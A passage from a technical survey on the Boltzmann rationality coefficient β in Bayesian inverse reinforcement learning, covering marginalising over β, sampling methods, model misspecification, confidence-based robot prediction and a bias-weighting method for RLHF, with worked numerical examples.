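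The joint posterior mode is the pair (β, r) with the highest posterior density. It leaves out the uncertainty about both, so it doesn't show how plausible other rewards are.

Marginalising keeps both kinds of uncertainty. If the priors on β and the reward are independent, the posterior for the reward is

P(r | D) ∝ P(r) ∫ P(D | r, β) p(β) dβ.

The same posterior can also be written as

P(r | D) = ∫ P(r | D, β) p(β | D) dβ.

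The second form shows that marginalising over β averages the answers from fixing β at each possible value, weighting each answer by that value's posterior probability. Values that explain the choices badly therefore get little weight.

Averaging over β makes the most sense when an anchor fixes the unit of reward. Without an anchor, the choices depend only on the scaled weights w, and averaging over β only changes the prior on w.

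### Six choices out of eight

Suppose two candidate rewards are equally plausible at first. Option a is better than option b by one unit under R₁, and b is better than a by one unit under R₂. The person chooses between a and b eight times and picks a six times.

Let p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)) be the probability of picking the better option. The likelihood is p⁶(1 − p)² under R₁ and p²(1 − p)⁶ under R₂. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of exp(4β) in favour of R₁, because a was picked four more times than b.

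| β | Likelihood under R₁ | Likelihood under R₂ | P(R₁) if β is fixed here | Posterior weight of this β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0083 | 0.0011 | 0.881 | 45.4% |
| 1.1 | 0.0111 | 0.00014 | 0.988 | 54.4% |
| 5 | 0.00004 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.999999998 | 0.2% |

A researcher who fixes β at 5 is practically certain of R₁. The maximum-likelihood estimate is log(6/2), or about 1.1, and plugging it in gives R₁ a probability of 0.988. Averaging over the three values, with equal prior weight on each, gives

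(0.0083 + 0.0111 + 0.00004) / (0.0083 + 0.0111 + 0.00004 + 0.0011 + 0.00014) = 0.94.

The value β = 5 has almost no effect on the average because it predicts the choices badly. At β = 5, a person picks the worse option only once in 150 choices, but under R₁ this person picked it twice in eight. That makes the likelihood under R₁ about 260 times lower than at β = 1.1. Under R₂ the person would have made six mistakes, which is far less likely still. So β = 5 strongly favours R₁ over R₂ even though it fits badly with both. A researcher who fixes β at 5 sees only the comparison between the rewards, not the bad fit. This is the danger in Ghosal and colleagues' proposition about suboptimal choices. At infinite β, a single mistake rules a reward out, so the eight choices would rule out both candidates.

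The average is below the plug-in answer because β = 0.5 is nearly as plausible as 1.1, and at 0.5 the person's choices are weaker evidence. The size of the gap depends on the prior for β. A flat prior on all positive values also gives 0.94, but a Gamma(1,1) prior, which favours low values, gives 0.87. With eight choices the prior still has a visible effect, so averaging over β still requires thinking about the prior.

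### The joint mode depends on how β is written

A probability density is probability per unit of β, so its height changes when the unit changes. If p(β) is the density on β, the same prior has the density β × p(β) on log β. The extra factor shifts the peak that a program searches for toward higher values of β.

With the Gamma(1,1) prior, the joint mode in the example is R₁ with β = 0.51. If the researcher writes the same prior as a density on log β, the mode is R₁ with β = 1.06. Treating β as known would then give R₁ a probability of 0.885 at the first value and 0.986 at the second.

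Switching from β to log β can even change which reward is chosen. Suppose instead that a is better under both candidate rewards, by 2 units under one and 0.5 units under the other. The prior gives the wide-gap reward 60% and the narrow-gap reward 40%, and β is uniform between 0 and 10. The person again picks a six times in eight. Both rewards can fit the choices equally well, with β = 0.55 for the wide gap and β = 2.2 for the narrow one, so on the scale of β the joint mode is at the wide-gap reward, which has the higher prior probability. On the scale of log β, the joint mode is at the narrow-gap reward, because that reward needs a β four times as large to fit equally well, which makes the extra factor four times as large.

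The marginal posterior gives the narrow gap 73% on either scale. An integral measures total probability, and when a researcher switches from β to u = log β, the extra factor in the density cancels the change in the width of each slice:

∫ P(D | r, β) p(β) dβ = ∫ P(D | r, eᵘ) p(eᵘ) eᵘ du.

The narrow gap does better here because the range of β values that fit it is four times as wide. The joint mode does not depend on that width.

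This holds only if the researcher converts the prior correctly. A flat prior on β and a flat prior on log β are different priors and can give different marginal posteriors. The maximum-likelihood plug-in is the same whether the researcher works with β or log β, because a likelihood is not a density in β.

### When plug-in and averaging agree

Let f(β) be the probability of a reward when β is fixed, and let β̂ be the plug-in estimate. If the posterior for β is narrow and centred near β̂, then

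P(r | D) ≈ f(β̂) + ½ f″(β̂) Var(β | D).

Averaging therefore differs from plugging in a single value by about half the curvature of f times the posterior variance of β. In the example, eight choices give β a variance of about 0.67, and the formula gives an average of 0.93, close to the exact 0.94 for a flat prior. If the person had also answered 200 calibration questions with a known gap of one unit and got 75% of them right, the variance would fall to about 0.03, and averaging would give 0.985, compared with 0.988 from plugging in.

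More choices about the unknown reward also bring the two answers closer, because both approach certainty. With 18 picks of a in 24 choices, the three-value average gives R₁ a probability of 0.9993 and the plug-in gives 0.999998. The difference is negligible for most purposes, but it matters for a robot that has to guard against a rare disaster, because the average leaves R₂ a chance of 1 in 1,400 and the plug-in leaves it 1 in 540,000.

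### Choosing questions and avoiding disasters

How β is handled often makes no difference to a robot that just maximises expected reward. After the eight choices, every procedure favours option a. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) cites an earlier result that planning with the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss. So how β is handled matters to such a robot only if it shifts the mean reward enough to change the best plan.

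The difference between the two probabilities can change the robot's decision when a wrong action loses much more than a right one gains. Suppose that acting on R₁ gains one unit if R₁ is right and loses 50 if R₂ is right, while doing nothing gains nothing. With the plug-in probability of 0.988 for R₁, acting gains 0.4 units on average, so the robot acts. With the averaged probability of 0.94, acting loses 2.1 units on average, so the robot should do nothing or ask again.

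The treatment of β also affects which question to ask next. The entropy over which reward is right is 0.09 bits under the plug-in and 0.33 bits under the average, so a robot that uses the plug-in to find the most informative question would move on to another subject too early. It would also see no value in a question whose right answer it already knows. A robot that averages over β can learn from such a question, because the answer is evidence of how careful the person is. In the example, one such question with a gap of one unit would raise the probability of R₁ from 0.939 to 0.944 if the person got it right, and lower it to 0.928 if they got it wrong.

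*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) provides the best evidence on cautious decisions. Its method estimates how badly a robot's learned policy might perform. It samples rewards from the posterior at a fixed β, which the paper writes as c, and requires the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to one. For each sampled reward, it computes how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one. It then sorts these losses and reports an upper confidence limit on, for example, their 95th percentile.

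To test the effect of c, Brown and Niekum simulated demonstrators who acted optimally 80% of the time and at random 20% of the time, in 200 random gridworlds. With c above 1 and up to 10, the true loss rarely exceeded the reported limits. With c = 50, the limits were tighter but often underestimated the true loss. Earlier papers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators. Brown and Niekum left the choice of c for a particular demonstrator to future work. Averaging over c would probably have helped, since the normalised weights give c a definite value and the random actions are strong evidence against c = 50.

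*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the same calculation to choose questions. The robot calculates the near-worst-case loss from each possible starting situation and asks for help in the one where it is highest. It stops asking when the highest loss falls below a threshold. If the assumed β is too high, the posterior narrows too fast, and the robot may stop asking while its policy is still risky.

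### Computing the marginal posterior

If there are few candidate rewards, a grid is enough. For a person who plans with Q*, the calculation goes as follows:

1. List the candidate rewards, all in the same unit, and a set of values for β.
2. For each reward, plan once to find Q*.
3. For each value of β, add up β Q*(s, a) − log Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)) over the observed actions.
4. Add the logarithms of the two priors, then exponentiate and rescale so that the whole grid sums to one.
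5. Add up the entries for each reward. The totals are the marginal posterior.

If the values of β are unevenly spaced, each value's prior weight has to account for the width of the interval it represents. Otherwise the grid spacing acts as a second prior. It also helps to subtract the largest log value before exponentiating, because the likelihoods of long demonstrations are too small for a computer to store.

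Planning is normally the slow part, but Q* does not depend on β, so the program only has to plan once per reward. With 1,000 candidate rewards and 20 values of β, it plans 1,000 times and evaluates 20,000 quick formulas. With the soft planner, the values depend on the product βr, so the program has to plan again whenever that product changes. If every reward has length 1, each of the 20,000 pairs of reward and β has a different product and needs its own planning run. In the maximum-entropy method that Kim and colleagues use for comparison, each demonstrator's soft values also come from equations that contain both the reward and that demonstrator's β.

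Grids become impractical with many features, since ten values for each of ten weights already make ten billion rewards, so programs draw samples instead. A Metropolis-Hastings sampler can alternate between proposing a new reward at the current β and proposing a new β at the current reward. With Q*, the steps for β need no planning, because the program can reuse the stored values. To get the marginal posterior of the reward, the researcher keeps the sampled rewards and ignores the β values sampled with them.

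Adding noise to log β is a convenient way to propose a new β because it keeps β positive. The acceptance ratio then needs a factor of β′/β, where β′ is the proposed value. Omitting this factor has the same effect as multiplying the prior by 1/β. If the prior density is positive at zero, as with Gamma(1,1), the posterior becomes improper in the same way as under a flat prior on log β.

A Gibbs step draws one unknown directly from its distribution given all the others, so the program never rejects a draw. This is easy when β is restricted to a grid, because the program can compute the posterior weight of each grid value at the current reward and draw a value with probability proportional to its weight. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* uses Gibbs steps to assign demonstrations to groups and Metropolis-Hastings steps to update each group's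 reward weights.

All these samplers work poorly if the anchor is weak, for example if only a prior on θ limits the size of the reward. The choices determine the product βθ precisely but not its two parts, so the posterior forms a long, narrow ridge along which β rises as θ shrinks. A sampler that takes small random steps has to keep them no longer than the ridge is wide, so it takes a very long time to travel along the ridge. With a hundred times as many choices, the ridge is about ten times narrower but not much shorter, and the sampler needs roughly a hundred times as many steps.

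Sampling w = βθ avoids the problem, because the choices determine w. The program draws w from its posterior, then splits each draw into β and θ. Under the length rule, β is the length of w and θ is its direction. If only the priors set the unit, the program draws β from its distribution given w (see the previous section) and divides w by β to get θ. The prior on w has to be the one that the priors on β and θ imply. This method works with both planners, since β and θ affect the choices only through w. It also lets the program propose any w, instead of only values of θ with a fixed size. Brown and Niekum, who sampled the normalised weights directly, had to modify their sampler so that every proposal kept the right size.

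### Bayesian IRL with a fixed coefficient

Most Bayesian IRL uses a single value of β rather than averaging over it. Bayesian IRL began with Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring points on a grid of rewards. For each proposed reward, it updates the optimal policy, usually with a few steps of planning from the previous one, and computes the likelihood, using the same β for every proposal. It then accepts or rejects the proposal by the Metropolis-Hastings rule.

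Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a faster sampler called ValueWalk. Finding Q* from a reward requires planning, but finding the reward from Q* takes one line of arithmetic:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)].

So ValueWalk proposes Q* values and computes the reward that would produce them. It uses the Q* values for the likelihood and the reward for the prior, with a correction for the change of variables. The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior and can take long steps to values that are still plausible. The table gives the seconds needed for each effectively independent sample in three gridworlds. The middle row is PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

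| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian steps | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Bajgar and colleagues compared samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk in their smallest gridworld and found matching posteriors. They set β to 3 unless they stated otherwise. Since β appears only in the likelihood, ValueWalk could in principle sample it as another unknown without extra planning. But only the prior, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, set the scale of the gridworld rewards, so the sampled β would depend on that standard deviation.

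Speed matters most in active learning, because the program may have to repeat the inference after each answer to a query. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the program restarted its sampler from scratch at each active learning step, with 100 warm-up steps followed by 200 to 1,000 more, depending on the environment.

Topper and colleagues chose β by hand when searching for the single most probable reward. The rewards they inferred depend on the history of a task, such as a reward for delivering coffee only after fetching it. If β was too low, rewards that fitted the demonstrations less well could look more plausible than the true one. If β was too high, similar rewards had such different likelihoods that the search got stuck, and the prior hardly mattered. They settled on β = 50 and then weakened the likelihood by raising it to the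 power 1/T, with T falling to 50, 200 or 300 depending on the task.

For large gaps in Q*, the strength of the evidence under this rule depends on β/T, which is between about 0.17 and 1 at those final settings. We can therefore infer little about the expert from the value of 50. The learned policies did at least as well as the noisy experts in all three tasks, earning 2.0 in the hardest, where the experts earned 1.37. The tuning therefore worked for its purpose, but it didn't measure how plausible the other rewards were.

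A researcher can also fix several coefficients at once. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, each feature has its own coefficient. When the robot asks a person to pay attention to certain features, the program gives those features a high coefficient in the new demonstrations and the others a low one. The underlying reward weights stay the same. The difference between the high and low coefficients is an assumption about how well people follow the request.

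Recent tests of whether a posterior is accurate tend to take β as given. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* approximates the posterior with normal distributions instead of sampling it. In 100 random gridworlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, but the program used the same β that had generated the demonstrations. The intervals therefore describe uncertainty about the reward when β is known, and they could be too narrow for a real person, whose β is unknown.

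In the paper's experiment with wrong values of β, a low β worked best when there were few demonstrations, but the true value worked better when there were more. The paper concludes that slightly underestimating β is safer than overestimating it, and leaves inferring β along with the Q* values to future work.

### Missing comparisons

A limited literature search found no reward-learning experiment that compares marginalising over β with plugging in an estimate while keeping the data, planner and reward prior the same. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis sampled β together with the reward, but they compared their sampler with methods that also differed in other ways.

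In Ghosal and colleagues' gridworld with very noisy people, the plug-in estimate of β did almost as well as the true β, so averaging over β could have reduced regret only slightly. But regret measures only how well the robot acts on its mean reward, not how it handles decisions that depend on unlikely rewards, such as when to stop asking questions. Brown and Niekum's results at c = 50 suggest that those decisions are more sensitive to β.

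## What the estimate measures when the model is wrong

Averaging over β accounts for uncertainty about its value, but still assumes that some value describes the person. The reward may lack a feature, the person may plan differently from the model, or the choices may come from several people. Maximum likelihood still returns a value of β in all of these cases, but that estimate also reflects the errors in the rest of the model.

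### Four ways to get a β of about 1

Suppose the unit of reward is fixed and, according to the model, the two options always differ by one unit. The estimate of β is then the log odds of picking the better option. The estimate is close to 1 for each of the following choosers.

**A careless person.** The model is right and β is 1, so the person picks the better option 73% of the time.

Suppose a person has β = 2 and cares equally about two features, but the model contains only feature 1. In half of the comparisons, the option with one more unit of feature 1 also has one more unit of feature 2, and the person picks it 98% of the time. In the other half, that option has one unit less of feature 2, so the two features cancel and the person picks it 50% of the time. Overall, the person picks it 74% of the time, so the estimate of β is 1.05.

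An impatient person chooses between one unit of reward now and two units a step later. The model has no discounting, so the gap between the options is one unit in the model. The person multiplies later rewards by 0.75, so the gap is only half a unit to them. With a true β of 2, they wait 73% of the time, and the estimate of β is 1.00.

Suppose half the people in a group have a scaled weight of 3 and half have 0. The first half pick the better option 95.3% of the time and the second half 50%, so the group average is 72.6%. The pooled estimate is log(0.726 / 0.274) = 0.98, although nobody in the group has a scaled weight near 0.98.

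The pooled estimate is also well below 1.5, the average of the two coefficients. Someone with β = 1.5 would pick the better option 82% of the time. Raising β from 1.5 to 3 adds 13 percentage points to that rate, while lowering it to 0 subtracts 32, so the random choosers lower the pooled estimate more than the careful ones raise it.

The error can be much larger. If the person with the extra concern had scaled weights of 10 and 20, they would nearly always follow feature 2. The estimate would be about 0, as if they chose at random, even though they hardly ever make a mistake. The estimate can also be too high. If more of feature 1 always came with more of feature 2, the person with β = 2 would get an estimate of 4.

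A β that absorbs errors can be useful. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it partly made up for short-sightedness. IRLEED instead models each person as having a mistaken reward, which adds many more unknowns.

### Pedestrians who leave the expected path

If β falls when a model stops fitting, a robot can use a low β as a warning not to trust the model's predictions. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to a small quadcopter flying in a room where a person was walking. They called β "model confidence".

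The model assumes that the person wants to reach a goal g by the shortest route. For a step u from position x,

Q(x, u) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖,

which is minus the length of the step and of the straight line that remains. The distance in metres is the anchor, so β has units of one over metres. Suppose the goal is 5 metres away. Stepping one metre sideways makes the trip 1.1 metres longer than stepping one metre straight ahead. At β = 10 the model makes the straight step about 59,000 times as likely as the sideways one, and at β = 0.05 only 6% more likely. A single sidestep is therefore strong evidence against β = 10.

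The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, evenly spaced on a log scale, and updates these probabilities after every observed step. Because people can be predictable one moment and not the next, it treats β as a hidden state that may change. Between observations it makes the probabilities slightly more equal, so older steps count for less. If the person might be heading for any of several known goals, the robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the goal and β. It predicts the person's position by averaging over this distribution, and it rejects any planned position where the probability of a collision is above 1%.

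Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the changing β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the version with a changing β kept a greater distance from them and reached its own goal sooner. When people visited two known goals and then returned to the start, which the robot did not count as a goal, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one with a changing β was several seconds faster. Both fixed values were extreme, so the experiment does not show that a changing β beats a sensible value in between.

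*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applied model confidence to a learned predictor of how other cars will move. In one scene, a car pulls out at a stop sign while the cars around it wait. An automated car that updated its confidence detected the possible collision 47.8 metres from the stop line. Without the updates, the automated car detected the possible collision at 5.8 metres and crashed. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) used hardware acceleration for this kind of inference.

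### A joint belief over the reward and β

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from predicting people to learning what they want. In the paper, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot evaluates each motion by three features: its speed, the cup's distance from the table, and how close the cup comes to a laptop. No weighting of these features can express a person's wish to keep the cup away from their body.

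The paper works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If Φ(x) lists the feature totals of a trajectory x, the model is

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x̄)).

After a demonstration x, the robot changes its belief b to

b′(θ, β) = P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(x | θ̄, β̄) b(θ̄, β̄),

where the sum runs over all the candidate pairs.

For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues fix the scale of β by requiring θ to have length 1. Each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1 before rescaling, which gives 19 different directions. β takes nine values from 0.01 to 100, roughly evenly spaced on a log scale, and every pair of θ and β has the same prior probability. Since β still depends on the units of the features, Bobu and colleagues recommend simulating a few demonstrations to decide what counts as a low β. The grid has no negative weights, so a careful person who wanted the cup high above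 the table would look inconsistent.

The sum in the choice model covers 1,500 trajectories that a motion planner generated for random values of θ. By the score equation for β, the best β for a given θ is above zero only if the demonstration's cost under that θ is below the average for those trajectories. A demonstration that depends on a feature missing from the model may do no better than average under any θ. The belief then shifts to the lowest β for every θ. At that β, every θ makes the demonstration about equally likely, so the robot's belief about θ hardly changes. The robot can also stop and ask for help when the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ.

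#### Four tests with demonstrations

Twelve people guided an arm with seven joints through the task by hand. When Bobu and colleagues asked them to avoid the laptop, a known feature, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct θ. One good demonstration alone gave a most probable β of 100. All 12 together still identified θ, but the most probable β was only about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop. As in the mixed group, a few poor demonstrations greatly lowered the pooled estimate.

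The robot had no feature for the cup's distance from the person's body. When people kept the cup away from their bodies, the belief spread over all values of θ at the lowest β, as intended. But when the person was in a different starting position, some people's motions also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Other people's motions passed close to the laptop and gave a low β. Combining all the demonstrations gave a fairly low β, with the laptop slightly more probable than the other explanations.

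In the last test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's model included this feature, computed as the cup's distance from the table summed over the whole motion. The best motion by that measure drops the cup to table height at once, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy and did not clearly identify θ, although all 12 together identified it clearly. The apparent noise came from a mismatch between the feature and people's idea of staying close to the table, not from carelessness.

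#### Learning from pushes

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The robot then has to react quickly, and updating a joint belief over many values of θ and β would take too long. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first. They assume that the person decides how the features should change and then picks a push that achieves the change. Let u be the push, a list of k torques, and let u* be the weakest push that would have changed the features in the same way. The estimate is

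β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where λ is the cost of effort. For example, take k = 7 and λ = 1. If ‖u‖² is 10 and the weakest sufficient push has ‖u*‖² = 9, then β̂ is 3.5. If 3 would have been enough, β̂ is 0.5, since most of the effort did nothing to the features that the robot knows about.

Here λ sets the scale of β̂, because θ does not appear in the formula and doubling λ halves β̂. The estimate also depends on how hard the person pushes. If pushing twice as hard changes the features about twice as much, both squared terms quadruple and β̂ falls to a quarter, even though the person aimed just as well.

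The robot does not use β̂ as a measure of rationality. It compares β̂ with values from earlier pushes, for which the researchers knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. From this comparison and the change in the features, it computes the probability p that its features explain the push. It then updates the weights:

new θ = θ − α p (Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)).

Here x_R is the planned motion, x_D is that motion bent by the push, and α is a step size. At p = 1 the robot learns from the push as usual, and at p = 0 it ignores the push. The value of λ does not affect p as long as the robot uses the same value for earlier and new pushes.

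The earlier pushes came from 12 more people. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). But it also varied more then, so a low β̂ could come from a clumsy push about a known feature. Pushes about unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would learn preferences that nobody had.

#### The user study

Bobu and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people who had never used the robot. Each person did four tasks with two versions of the program, one that estimated β and one that fixed it and learned fully from every push. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each error, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the desired motion beforehand, so they all had the same goal.

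| Measure | Feature known | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between actual and desired feature totals | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How far the estimated weights wandered | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing from it but still doesn't learn the missing feature.

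The study is good evidence that β̂ helps a robot decide which pushes to ignore. It included only 12 people, so the lack of a significant difference on known features does not show that estimating β is harmless there. The study also did not test whether β̂ can distinguish a missing feature from a careless person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot distinguish a wrong set of candidate rewards from a wrong choice model.

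### Why a rich reward model can hide the problem

Bobu and colleagues consider another limitation more fundamental. For almost any single input, a rich set of candidate rewards will include one that explains it fairly well, so the robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a person's behaviour has nothing to do with any of the robot's d features, and that these features are independent and standard normal over the alternatives. One demonstration will still differ from the average on every feature by chance, and the best-fitting θ points in the direction of those differences. The estimate of β is then about √d. With three features that is 1.7, and with a hundred it is 10, so a robot with a hundred features would conclude that the person was very consistent.

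With n such demonstrations, the chance differences partly cancel, and the estimate of β falls to about √(d/n). With a hundred features, a hundred demonstrations bring it down to about 1. The demonstrations also need to be varied. If people always start from a position where avoiding their own body also means avoiding the laptop, more demonstrations will only make the robot more certain of the wrong reward.

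### Coefficients that vary with the situation

To describe people who are careful in one situation and careless in another, Lerner proposed letting β depend on the state s. If C(s) is the cost of a state, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

exp(−Σ β(s) C(s)),

where the sum runs over the states it visits. Both β(s) and C(s) are weighted sums of the state's features. The method is meant to estimate where each person departs from good behaviour, and it assumes that everyone has the same costs.

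A low β(s) in this formula makes the state's penalty count for less, rather than making choices random. Suppose one route passes through a state with a penalty of 3 and β = 1, and the other through a state with a penalty of 4 and β = 0.5. Multiplying each penalty by its β gives 3 and 2, so the model predicts that the person takes the route with the larger penalty 73% of the time. Someone who was merely careless would take it at most half the time. β(s) is therefore closer to a measure of how much the person neglects a penalty than of how randomly they choose.

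Lerner also recognises that one person's behaviour cannot show which set of weights belongs to the cost and which to β, because swapping the two sets leaves every product β(s)C(s) unchanged. In his gridworld example, the cost weights were (0, 1) and the β weights were (1, 100), but the reverse assignment implies the same behaviour. He reports that the program recovered the true weights from a small set of candidates. The swapped pair has the same likelihood, so the candidates or the prior must have excluded it. He describes the result as preliminary and did not run the experiments he had planned with human data.

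Data from several people rule out most swaps, but β can still trade off against the cost. If β(s) and C(s) can take any form, multiplying the cost of each state by any positive number c(s) and dividing everyone's β(s) by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. This leaves one free number for every state, compared with only one in total when β is constant. The data can show that Ana responds twice as strongly as Ben in the kitchen, but not whether both are careful there or kitchens matter more to both of them. Requiring weighted sums of features removes much of this freedom, but the overall scale must still be fixed.

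One could instead let β(s) multiply the Q* values in state s, so that a low β(s) does make choices there random. If the reward can differ for every state and action, the same trade is possible. In each state, one can keep the best action's value, multiply every other action's shortfall from it by c(s), and divide β(s) by c(s). The Bellman equation then gives a different reward that implies the same choices.

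#### Lowering β where bias is likely

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each comparison its own β but does not estimate it from the choices. A language model acts as a judge and gives the probability D that the person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The program then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))).

In the larger experiment, k was 30 and the threshold t was 0.4. A score of 0.2 gives β = 0.998 and a score of 0.6 gives β = 0.002, so the rule works almost like a filter.

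The paper tested the method on questions with known right answers, using simulated labels instead of human annotators. Three quarters of the labels marked the biased answer as the preferred one. A language model picked the right answer 42.4% of the time before any training and 67.6% of the time after training with the varying β. After training with any of the fixed values of β, or with random ones, it picked the right answer less than 2% of the time.

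The invariance explains why no fixed β helped. For a single question with these labels, a reward model with β = 1 gives the biased answer a reward 1.1 higher than the right one. With β = 0.5 the difference is 2.2, so the biased answer still has the higher reward. With the varying β, if the judge scores the biased answer 0.6 and the right one 0.2, the three biased labels count for so little that the right answer's reward is about 5.6 higher.

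The improvement therefore depends on β differing between the two possible answers to the same question. When the program used only a score for how likely the question was to provoke bias, accuracy on a smaller data set was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β.

But a coefficient that depends on the answer is not a Boltzmann rationality coefficient, because the probabilities of the possible answers no longer add up to 1. With the reward difference of 5.6, the formula gives the right answer a probability of 0.996 and the biased one 0.497, which add up to 1.49. This β is better thought of as a training weight that expresses how far the judge trusts an answer.

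The method assumes that the judge can recognise bias, and the researchers tuned k and t on questions whose right answers they knew. Across types of bias, improvement had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the judge's accuracy. There was almost no improvement where the judge did little better than guessing. Matters of taste have no right answer to check against, so a judge could dismiss a real preference as a bias. The researchers also raise this risk of paternalism.

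### Checks that separate the explanations

The four choosers at the start of this section have nearly the same estimate of β, but further questions can tell them apart.

| Who is choosing | Same answer when asked twice | β when the modelled gap doubles | β when nothing is delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless person | 61% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Person with an extra concern | 73% | 1.37 | 1.05 |
| Impatient person | 61% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
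| Mixed group | 70% | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Repeating questions is a simple way to detect systematic behaviour that the model misses. In every row, the fitted model predicts that people will give the same answer to a repeated question about 61% of the time. People who do so more often are following a pattern that the model leaves out, unless they remember their earlier answer.

The last two columns show β fitted separately to different types of question. If the model is right, the values should agree apart from sampling error. They should also agree between early and late questions, or between comparisons and demonstrations if people find both equally easy. The reward must stay the same across the types, because otherwise a difference in β may only reflect a difference in the reward's size. Agreement does not prove that the reward is right, as Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of severely myopic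 people showed.

Testing predictions on held-out choices works best if the researcher holds out whole people or whole tasks. With a random split, the model for the person with the extra concern predicts that they pick the better option 74% of the time, which matches the observed rate. In a new task where more of feature 1 always comes with more of feature 2, the model still predicts 74%, but the person picks the better option 98% of the time. For the mixed group, the pooled model predicts a 73% chance of a correct answer even from someone who has just given nine correct answers in a row, when the true chance is about 95%.

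Residuals can suggest what the model is missing. The residual for an option is 1 if the person picked it and 0 if not, minus the predicted probability that they would. For the person with the extra concern, the average residual for the option with more of feature 1 is +0.24 when it also has more of feature 2, and −0.24 when it has less. With 50 comparisons of each kind, the standard error is about 0.06, so the pattern would be clear. For a careless person, both averages would be near zero. The researcher has to plot residuals against features that are not in the model, or against nonlinear functions or combinations of those that are, because logistic regression makes the residuals sum to zero when weighted by any feature it already includes.

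If a pattern appears, the researcher can fit a richer reward model and compare its predictions on held-out choices. In the example, adding feature 2 improves the log-likelihood by about 0.18 per choice, or about 18 over a hundred choices. A rise in the estimated β doesn't show that the richer model is better, because β also tends to rise when the researcher adds irrelevant features. A flexible model that predicts choices directly, without a reward, can serve as a benchmark. If it predicts new choices much better than every reward model, the planner or the choice rule may be wrong. If it does no better, the remaining inconsistency could come from carelessness or from something nobody measured.
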